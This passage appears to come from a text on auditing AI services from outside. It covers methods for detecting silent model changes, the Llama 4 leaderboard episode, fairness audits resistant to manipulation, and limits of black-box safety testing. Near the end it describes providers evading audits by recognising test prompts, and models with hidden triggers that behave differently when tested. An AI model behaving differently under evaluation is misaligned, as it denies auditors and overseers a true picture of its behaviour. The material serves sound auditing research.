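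A reseller may also announce that it uses a cheaper model when it is busy. Miao and colleagues point out that their method can then estimate how often the reseller switches, since the auditor already knows which substitute to look for. Her results will depend on the time of day, so if she tests at night and applicants apply at noon, she will measure a different mixture of models from the one they face.

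A service can also choose the system according to the prompt. In 2025, Anthropic meant to send short and long requests to separate groups of servers, but a fault sent some short ones to the wrong group. When such a rule works, the stability assumption can hold, because the same prompt always reaches the same kind of system. But two prompts that differ only slightly may reach different systems. If the limit is 10,000 tokens and Aisha Mahmoud's name takes one token more than Anna Miller's, a few of Aisha's CVs will cross the limit when Anna's don't. The problem is larger for LIME, because deleting words from a long CV can move many of its variants to the other system. The explanation would then reflect the routing rule as well as the hiring model.

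An auditor who is studying the model should remove this effect by sending requests to one system at a time, where the service allows it, and testing each system separately. If she is auditing the hiring tool, she should leave the routing on, because an applicant whose CV goes to a worse model because her name is longer has received worse treatment, even if each model treats long and short names alike.

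## Monitoring language model services for unannounced changes

An auditor who has no trusted reference copy can test the stability assumption directly by comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones, if the test is cheap enough to repeat every day or every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and three colleagues, mentions a project that ran benchmarks on five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

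The same paper lists three known changes that such monitoring should catch. In 2025, the system prompt (standing instructions) for the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X was modified three times. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. The system prompt is part of the serving set-up $s$, so examining a copy of Grok's weights would not have revealed the changes.

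Providers' own documents are of limited help in detecting changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated for safety. Six also had terms of service that could discourage outside testing.

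In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested OpenAI's system fingerprint as a signal of model changes. They sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different fingerprints, and the most common one came with only 8.4 percent of the answers. The most stable of the six names still returned 37. Running a new audit whenever the fingerprint changed, as Facchini proposed, would therefore have meant auditing almost constantly.

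Fingerprints are still informative in bulk. The general name "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprints with one of its dated versions and none with the other two, which shows that OpenAI was sending "gpt-4o" requests to that version. An auditor who collected fingerprints for weeks could notice a switch to another version, but she can conclude very little from one new fingerprint.

### One letter in, one token out

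Log probability tracking uses the shortest possible conversation. The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token back, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider). She ignores which token the service picked. Because the log probabilities fluctuate slightly, she sends the request ten times, and ten times again later. She then averages each token's log probability within each batch and computes

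$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens seen in either batch, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the first and second batch. If a token is missing from one answer's list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its real value cannot be higher.

Suppose there are only two tokens. The first averages −0.50 in the first batch and −0.60 in the second, and the other goes from −1.20 to −1.05. Then $S$ is (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. A permutation test with $B$ random splits of the 20 answers shows whether noise alone could produce this:

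$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \ge S\}$$

Here $S^{(b)}$ is the value from the $b$-th random split. If 3 of 1,000 splits give 0.125 or more, $p$ is 0.003, and she concludes that something has changed.

Fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities a little for almost any prompt. Even the letter "x" can therefore reveal an update meant to change, say, how a model handles legal questions. The team compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1 percent better than "x".

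### A benchmark of small changes

Measuring how sensitive a method is requires models with known changes. The team built the TinyChange benchmark, which makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest fine-tuning change is a single step on a single conversation. The team used the benchmark on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed the test prompts with other traffic so that the answers would contain realistic noise.

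They compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would have an AUC of 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
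| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. For log probability tracking, a round is one request, so the auditor needs ten hours to collect ten new answers.

Log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). Its advantage is much clearer for small changes. To reach an AUC of 0.9, Model Equality Testing required deleting half of the model's weights, the algebra questions a sixteenth, and log probability tracking about one in a thousand. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes far smaller changes. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

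### Four months of hourly checks

A method that runs every hour needs a very low rate of false alarms. With the usual 5 percent threshold, an auditor who tested an unchanged endpoint hourly would get about 440 false alarms a year.

The team therefore used a much stricter rule when it monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It compared each endpoint's latest 24 answers with the previous 24 and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This rule gave up much of the sensitivity the method had shown on TinyChange, so the field study could have missed many small updates.

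Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. Two of the 37 are duplicates, because the free and paid versions of a model changed together.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because these made up most of the sample, about 152 of the 189 endpoints judging by the providers. Open-weight endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year each and the others about 0.3 times. The difference is real, but it rests on only three changes in closed models. Hosting companies can change the software, precision or hardware used to run an open-weight model, though its users might expect more stability because the weights are public.

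In June and July 2025, the team asked some of the providers about changes it had noticed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a specific change, so it is unknown how many of the 37 detected changes were real.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. Ristea and Mavroudis found constantly changing fingerprints, but they collected them some months later, so the two results do not conflict directly. Still, the results suggest that many of the changes behind a new fingerprint barely affect the answers.

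### Why near-ties are so sensitive

Only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues, mostly the same team, therefore developed a second method that needs only the chosen token, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

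With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

where $g$ is the gap between their scores and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.05. The table shows the first token's probability before and after.

| Temperature | Gap goes from 0 to 0.05 | Gap goes from 2 to 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 51.2% | 88.1% to 88.6% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 62.2% | 100% to 100% |
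| 0.01 | 50% to 99.3% | 100% to 100% |

At a low temperature, the same tiny update makes one of the tied prompt's two equally likely outputs nearly certain and has no visible effect on the other prompt.

Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. If an update changes the gap by a small amount $\delta$, the probability moves by about $\delta\,p(1-p)/T$. The variance of a single answer is $p(1-p)$. Squaring the movement and dividing by the variance gives, for two tokens,

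$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

For an exact tie, $p$ is one half, so this equals $\delta^2/4T^2$ and grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the division by $T^2$. They prove the same for any number of tokens. If $k$ is the number of tokens that share the highest score, then

$$\lim_{T \to 0} \text{SNR}^2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = 1 \\ \infty & \text{if } k \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

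They call this a phase transition because detection goes directly from nearly impossible to very easy. The second line holds for almost every possible change to the weights, except those that move all the tied scores by the same amount and so preserve the tie.

Rounding and batching make tokens with nearly equal scores behave as if they were tied, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The same effect is why an unchanged model's answers can change at temperature zero.

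### From a border input to an alarm

The method, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a large number of one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows.
2. She keeps five prompts that produced more than one answer.
3. She sends each of the five 50 times and records the answers as a reference.
4. Each time she wants to test the service, she sends each prompt three more times.
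5. She compares the first tokens of the new answers with the reference.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. With $k$ equally likely tokens, $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones, the chance of a false alarm for one prompt is at most

$$k\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^{n_1} + k\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^{n_2}$$

For two tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, the first term is practically zero and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The test thus gives a false alarm for an unchanged model a quarter of the time, the same probability as three coin tosses all landing the same way. Eight new answers would reduce the false alarm rate to under 1 percent.

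Using more prompts makes this simple rule more prone to false alarms. With five prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the new answers were from the reference and averaged this distance over the prompts. When a prompt has two possible answers, the distance is the difference between how often the first one appears in the new answers and how often it appears in the reference. If the reference is split evenly, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17.

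The average for an unchanged model reaches 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, which happens about once in 1,000 tests. A model that has changed to always answer a given prompt the same way scores 0.5 every time. Checking that a high score persists for several days removes most of the remaining false alarms.

This calculation assumes the three new answers are independent, so the auditor should spread the queries over the day instead of sending them all at once.

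On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 for a similar amount and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour. On the same basis, log probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year rather than $0.14, which is closer to the price of B3IT.

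### Eight changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers but excluded expensive models. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73 percent of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76 percent, and including models that have to reason before they answer raised it to 78 percent.

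Border inputs are specific to a model. A prompt that was a border input at one provider had 2.4 times higher odds than other prompts of being one for the same model at another provider, but only 1.07 times higher odds for a different model. Border inputs also depend on how the model is served. In an earlier search, the team found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service, but none in about 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon's.

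The monitoring started before the search on 131 endpoints and used a different set of endpoints. From 93 candidates, the team chose 53 with at least one border input and tested them once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer one on 23 January, so the team suggests that the other two may have made a similar swap, though neither has confirmed it.

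The confirmed case is good evidence that the method works on a live service, but little evidence of its sensitivity, since much cruder tests would also detect a switch to a model twice the size. The counting rule was also strict. If the reference answers to every prompt split 60 to 40 and the model then always gives the more common answer, the distance is only 0.4 and the change is not counted.

Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints comes to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints at different times and used different rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes became more frequent.

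### Fingerprints from a fixed set of prompts

After a model changes, its old border inputs may no longer produce ties, and the auditor has to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which avoids this search by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. But each fingerprint takes 800 requests, compared with 15 for a B3IT test.

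Stability Monitor converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers. For each prompt, it compares the vectors $X$ from an earlier fingerprint with the vectors $Y$ from a new one using the energy distance

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further answers from the same fingerprints as $X$ and $Y$. Like the discrepancy in Model Equality Testing, it is zero if nothing has changed. The system adds up the results for all the prompts and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. It then accumulates the evidence from one fingerprint to the next, much as the betting test for fairness accumulates imaginary money, so that checking repeatedly does not keep adding false alarms.

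Leshin and colleagues tested this on their own server by changing the model family, the model version, the serving software, the numerical precision and the temperature, one at a time. The system detected each of the first four changes with the next fingerprint and raised no false alarms. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Because the test covered only five kinds of change, it provides little evidence about how often false alarms would occur over a year.

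They also monitored several companies that served the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra counted as a change. Such a service may be alternating between several set-ups, which would leave auditors no single stable version to measure. In December, the system flagged a change at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

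Other fingerprints are meant to identify a model, so small changes to the model must not affect them. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44 in total. At one setting, the test with the full set of questions wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same percentage of impostors.

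That is useful for checking a reseller once, but far too error-prone for an hourly alarm. The same model's answers also vary considerably between providers. On a scale from 0 to 1, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, the same model at two providers by 0.23, and two different models by 0.46. Bruckner did not measure how the fingerprints change over several months, so an auditor would have to renew the reference periodically without knowing how often.

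### What alarms miss and what sets them off

An alarm shows that the answers to the test prompts have changed, but the change may be unrelated to what the auditor is studying. At one of the 189 endpoints, run by the company Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different pieces of text, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. If the model behind the hiring tool set off such an alarm, the gap between Anna and Aisha could still be 2 points, and the auditor would have to send her paired CVs again to find out. She can use the alarm to decide when to resend them and, if she is in the middle of an audit, where to divide her data.

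The absence of an alarm is just as hard to interpret. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the first token unchanged. A one-letter prompt also won't trigger a filter that acts only on CVs or reach a server reserved for long inputs. A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first, has less than a one in five chance of affecting any of 24 hourly answers.

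Most monitoring starts a new conversation for every question, so it would miss a provider switching models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies this kind of switch and finds that a model continuing another model's conversation resembles the earlier model on a fingerprinting test. A test within the conversation could therefore identify the wrong model.

A provider can also evade the tests on purpose. The prompt "x" sent every hour is easy to recognise, and Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller could send suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, no set of test prompts can expose a provider that knows the prompts and has tuned the new system to answer them like the old one. Bruckner hopes to make the tests harder to recognise by constantly rewording everyday questions, but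 has not yet tested whether the fingerprints still work after rewording.

Some services don't return the output that these methods need. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, which made one-token monitoring more expensive there. Amazon hides the reasoning of two open-weight OpenAI models, so Chauvin and colleagues could not see the first token. Bruckner excluded some leading models because they used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer, a sign of hidden reasoning. Models that reason before they answer are therefore among the hardest to monitor from outside, because the first visible word may depend on a long text that the auditor never sees.

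The hiring tool is even more restrictive, because it takes only CVs and returns only "interview" or "reject". The auditor could still use border inputs by looking for CVs that sometimes get "interview" and sometimes "reject", and resubmitting them every day. She would need such CVs under both names, in case an update affects only one group. She would also have to check that the tool doesn't treat resubmitted CVs differently, since a duplicate filter would look like a change in the model.

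## When the tested version differs from the one the public gets

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score ranked second, but it belonged to "an experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena then tested the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

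Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many users had already found that the released model behaved very differently from the experimental version on LMArena, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. The experimental version gave longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, it fell only from second to fifth place, so the two versions probably also differed in ways this correction doesn't capture. The released version's drop to 32nd makes the difference look larger than it was, because neighbouring models on the list often have nearly the same score.

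heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed uneven quality on hosting services that still had to adjust their software, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Accidental differences between servers can make quality uneven, but they don't explain the two rankings, since Meta had entered a different model from the one it released.

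LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena's rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions, and the name of Meta's entry did end in "Experimental". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts part of the blame for the site's wider problems on LMArena, which had made concessions to certain large providers over time.

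In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with the project, so he may have been repeating what others told him. When Meta presented its next model that April, Fortune (2026) mentioned the episode and made its praise conditional on independent tests.

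The votes on LMArena were real, and nothing suggests that the experimental version changed during the voting. More votes would only have ranked more precisely a model that nobody could download. LMArena could rank both versions and show the difference because the released weights were public. An auditor of a hiring tool usually has only one version to test, so they can't make this comparison.

### Choosing queries that still hold after a switch

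Suppose a company shows the auditor one model and replaces it after she has finished. She can resend her old queries, so the new model has to give the same answers to them. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether she can choose her queries so that matching the old answers is enough to keep her result valid.

They measure fairness by statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which compares how often the model says yes to each group:

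$$\mu(h) = P(h(x)=1 \mid \text{group A}) - P(h(x)=1 \mid \text{group B})$$

This compares the two groups of applicants with whatever qualifications they have, whereas the paired CVs differ only in the name.

The auditor knows the family $\mathcal{H}$ that the model $h$ belongs to, for example all linear formulas. After she has sent a set of queries $S$, some members of the family would have given exactly the same answers. Yan and Zhang call these the version space, $\mathcal{H}(h,S)$. Her estimate $\hat\mu$ is manipulation-proof to within $\epsilon$ if

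$$\max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}(h,S)} |\mu(h') - \hat\mu| \le \epsilon$$

The company can switch to any model that agrees with the recorded answers, and the auditor's estimate will still be off by at most $\epsilon$.

Suppose, for example, that a tool invites every applicant who scores at least $t$ on a test. The auditor knows the rule but not the value of $t$. Group A's scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100, and group B's from 0 to 80.

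| Threshold | Group A invited | Group B invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| 80 | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| 92 | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The gap is 25 points for every threshold from 20 to 80. The auditor submits one applicant with a score of 20 and another with 80. If the tool rejects the first and invites the second, the threshold lies between their scores and the gap must be 25 points. She still doesn't know the threshold, but the company can later move it from 30 to 75 without making her result wrong. If the company moved it to 85, the tool would reject the applicant with 80, and she would notice if she sent that query again.

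Scores of 8 and 92 would have been a worse choice. If the tool rejects 8 and invites 92, the gap could be from 10 to 25 points. Her best estimate is the midpoint, 17.5, which may be wrong by up to 7.5 points.

She won't always finish in two queries. If the tool invites the applicant with a score of 20, the threshold is 20 or lower and the gap could be anything from 0 to 25 points. Three steps of bisection then bring her within 2 points. This is an adaptive audit, so the model has to stay the same while she queries it. If the threshold were 50, an auditor who ignored it and compared random samples would need about 4,500 applicants from each group for the same precision.

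Yan and Zhang describe the best possible strategy as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer. If $V$ is the set of models still possible, the number of queries needed is

$$\text{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gaps in } V \text{ span at most } 2\epsilon \\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $V[x,y]$ contains the models in $V$ that answer $y$ to query $x$. At each step the auditor picks the query whose worst answer leaves her the least work. They prove that no deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case. Computing this strategy is intractable in general, so they also offer a randomised method that needs somewhat more queries but that a computer can run.

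### Why this fails for flexible models

Two queries were enough because each answer from a threshold tool lets an auditor infer many others. If the tool rejects a score of 20, it also rejects every lower score. A more flexible model may not follow this pattern.

Yan and Zhang give an example of how random sampling can then fail. Suppose group A has 200 applicants, the tool rejects everyone in group B, and the auditor tests a random 100 applicants from group A. If the tool invites 50 of them, she estimates a gap of 50 percentage points, which is probably close. But if the family contains a model for every combination of answers, those 100 results don't constrain the answers for the other 100 applicants. The company could switch to a model that gives the same answers for the tested applicants but rejects all the others, for a gap of 25 points, or invites them all, for a gap of 75.

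Choosing the applicants more cleverly doesn't help against such a family, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* gives the exact range of gaps that remain possible. If the auditor has tested a share $s_A$ of group A and $s_B$ of group B, then

$$\text{range of possible gaps} = 2 - (s_A + s_B)$$

Before the auditor tests anyone, the gap between the two groups can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200 points. Suppose there are 300 applicants in group A and 700 in group B, and she tests 10 percent of each. The range is still 180 points. Using the same 100 tests on group A alone would reduce it to 167 points, because each person is a larger share of the smaller group. Which people she tests within a group doesn't affect the range.

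An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses is in the same position, because she can't rule any kind out. This is the realistic case for a hiring tool built on a large language model.

The paper also tested four common kinds of model on three data sets, with 500 combinations of model and settings. The auditor queried 10 percent of each data set. On the two larger sets, linear models and perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network) left very little room for a switch. Models built from decision trees could leave almost the full range of 2. On the smallest set, with 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely enough to be hard to audit.

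Manipulation-proof auditing can therefore be useful for a simple scoring formula, such as one a lender might use, if the company discloses the formula's general form. For flexible models, the range describes the worst a company could do. A company would soon attract attention if it invited everyone in one group and nobody in the other, but it might not if it widened a gap from 2 points to 10, which the formula also allows.

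### Updates that preserve the gap

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu object that Yan and Zhang's method can restrict an honest company too much. The answers to the required queries may determine almost the entire model, so a company that has to keep them all can hardly update it. The threshold example avoids this problem only because the gap happens to stay the same over a wide range.

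An alternative is to let the model's answers change as long as its statistical parity, measured as the absolute gap between two groups' rates of positive answers, stays the same. The auditor estimates this gap from a random sample of the current model's answers, and doesn't need to know what kind of model it is. In weak auditing, she then has to find one model with the same gap in the family the company wants to move to. In strong auditing, she has to find exactly the set of models in that family with the same gap, called the prospect class. Both tasks are possible for any finite family, but not for every infinite one.

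Suppose the hiring tool is a language model with a measured gap of 10 points, and the company wants to replace it with a simple threshold on the same test. According to the table, the prospect class consists of two thresholds, 8 and 92, which both have a gap of 10 points. With a threshold of 8, the tool invites everyone in group A and 90 percent of group B. With 92, it invites 10 percent of group A and nobody from group B. Both updates preserve statistical parity, so an auditor who approves updates on this basis also needs to check the invitation rates or their ratio, which is 0.9 with the first threshold and 0 with the second.

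The absolute value also hides which group the model favours, so an update that turned a 10-point advantage for group A into one for group B would count as preserving the property. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) keeps the sign for this reason. This newer method compares people from different groups to learn where the model favours one over the other, without reconstructing the model. The auditor can then report where the bias is, and the company reveals less about a product that competitors might want to copy.

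The newer method also allows for an owner who alters some answers to hide a gap. Its guarantee holds if the chance of altering any one comparison stays below one half, regardless of what happened in earlier comparisons. This condition suits occasional interference, but it does not appear to cover an owner who consistently shows the auditor a different model, because repeating a comparison would then produce the same altered answer every time.

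### What a second source can reveal

In the cases so far, the auditor examined the real model before the company changed it. If the company gives her access through a special interface, she may never query the model that applicants face. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with only that interface cannot detect a substitute that meets the fairness threshold. If the substitute's answers are fair and consistent, an honest company with a fair model could have given exactly the same ones, and more queries would only tell her more about the substitute.

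An auditor needs a source that the company doesn't control, or at least doesn't adjust for her. During the 2024 European elections, researchers compared TikTok's official research interface with what its users could see and found that the two differed significantly. Such a difference may come from a fault rather than an intent to mislead, but either way, results from one interface may not apply to the other.

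Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have since rewritten their paper around this idea. The auditor sends some queries through the audit interface and gets corresponding results from a trusted source, such as the ordinary website. The two rarely match exactly, even if the company is honest. An audit interface might have a field for gender, for instance, while the website accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to infer gender from the first name. She therefore needs to know how often the results would differ if the company were honest, much as she needs a noise floor for repeated prompts.

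Let $q$ be that honest mismatch rate, and let $\gamma$ be the share of cases in which the two interfaces really give different decisions. She should then see mismatches at a rate of

$$\gamma(1-q) + (1-\gamma)q$$

Suppose she checks 100 CVs and $q$ is 6 percent. An honest company would produce about 6 mismatches, and would produce 11 or more by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so she raises the alarm at 11 or more. If the interfaces really differ on 20 percent of CVs, she can expect about 24 mismatches and will almost certainly raise the alarm. If they differ on 5 percent, she can expect about 10 and will miss the difference slightly more often than not.

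Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check loses its power if the company supplies the figure for $q$, since too high a figure makes real differences look like ordinary mismatches. They recommend estimating $q$ from independent sources, such as a census.

A test of the method used American income data and a model that gave women favourable predictions only 24 percent as often as men, far below the required 80 percent. The simulated audit interface reversed the model's decision for 32 percent of the women it had rejected, which was enough for an auditor with no second source to pass the company. An auditor who checked 127 of her 750 queries against a second source detected the difference 70 percent of the time, using a method that inferred gender from names with 94.2 percent accuracy.

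The 70 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts about 43 mismatches in 127 checks, compared with 7 for an honest company. A gap that large should make detection nearly certain. The discrepancy may arise because many of the 127 people were men, whose answers were the same on both interfaces. An auditor planning her own check should count only cases where she has reason to expect a difference.

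The method also assumes that the website treats the auditor like any other user. Using ordinary accounts makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a language model's answers vary randomly, mismatches may be so common even without deception that she has to compare invitation rates on the two interfaces instead of individual answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want regulators to guarantee auditors access to the interface the public uses, in addition to any special one. That seems a modest demand, and such access would have settled the question about Maverick.

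### Checking the answers against private knowledge

An auditor with no second interface may still know what sensible answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes that she collect her own cases with known correct answers and check whether the model's answers are both fair and reasonably accurate, because answers adjusted to look fair are usually less accurate than the real model's.

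Suppose an auditor has 100 CVs, 50 from each of two groups, and experienced recruiters have agreed on whom to invite. She expects a competent tool to disagree with them on no more than 15 CVs. The company's real tool disagrees on 10, and invites 30 applicants from group A and 20 from group B. To show her answers without this gap, the company must change at least 10 of them. If the recruiters agreed with the tool's real answers on those 10 CVs, the number of disagreements rises to 20 and she notices. She would not notice if she allowed 25 disagreements.

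The choice of that limit and secrecy are therefore both crucial. The paper proves that the check offers no protection if the company knows both the auditor's cases and her limit, because it can then take them into account. A public benchmark is therefore unsuitable. The same result partly explains why manipulation-proof auditing is difficult when the auditor's only prior knowledge is the family of models that the company has declared.

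An honest company can also fail the check. If the recruiters themselves favoured group A, the results of a tool that treats the groups equally will differ from their decisions more often than a biased tool's would. The paper excludes this case by assuming that an honest model always stays within the limit. An auditor can't rely on that assumption in hiring, where past decisions are often the reason for the audit. A failed check is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove a substitution.

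### Rare conditions that a test never meets

An auditor may test the same model the public uses, served the same way, and still reach the wrong conclusion. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but sold in a snowy region.

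Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test cases that meet the condition. The chance that $m$ random tests all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If one case in 1,000 involves snow, the tester needs 1,000 cases on average to see the first, about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and about 4,600 for 99 percent. Until a snow case appears, a car that fails in snow produces the same results as one that handles it well.

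Srivastava turns this into a limit on how well anyone can predict the failure rate in use. Let $\delta$ be the share of real cases that meet the condition, and $L$ how much more often the model fails in those cases. For any method of estimation, there is a model for which the average error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose half of a customer's trips are in snow, and the car always fails in snow but never otherwise. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 1,000, the bound is 11 percentage points after 100 random tests and 0.6 points after 3,000. The problem is therefore severe when there are few tests or the condition is very rare, and it shrinks once the tester has probably encountered the condition.

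A tester who suspects snow can look for it. Srivastava proves that choosing queries adaptively doesn't remove the limit in the worst case, where the condition follows no pattern the tester could discover. But the bound for that case is at most $\varepsilon L/4$, which is 0.025 percentage points when $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000. A stronger result uses cryptography to describe a model whose trigger no tester could find in a reasonable time, even though every real case contains it. This shows that outside testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour, but it is a mathematical construction and doesn't show how common such models are.

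Like the hiring model that the auditor tested only on software engineers, the car can be stable, meeting all four conditions for years, so a monitor that looks for drift would detect nothing. Sending the same CVs through a second interface to the hiring model wouldn't help either, because both interfaces would return the same results. If a model can detect that it is being tested, the hidden condition that changes its behaviour can be the test itself.

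The auditor lacks cases from actual use. Srivastava suggests examining the model's internals for signs of the hidden condition, using a method that also draws on real cases. If the auditor can get those cases and judge the outcomes herself, she may not need the internals to estimate the failure rate. With about 740 randomly chosen real cases, she could estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however rare the condition was in her original tests.
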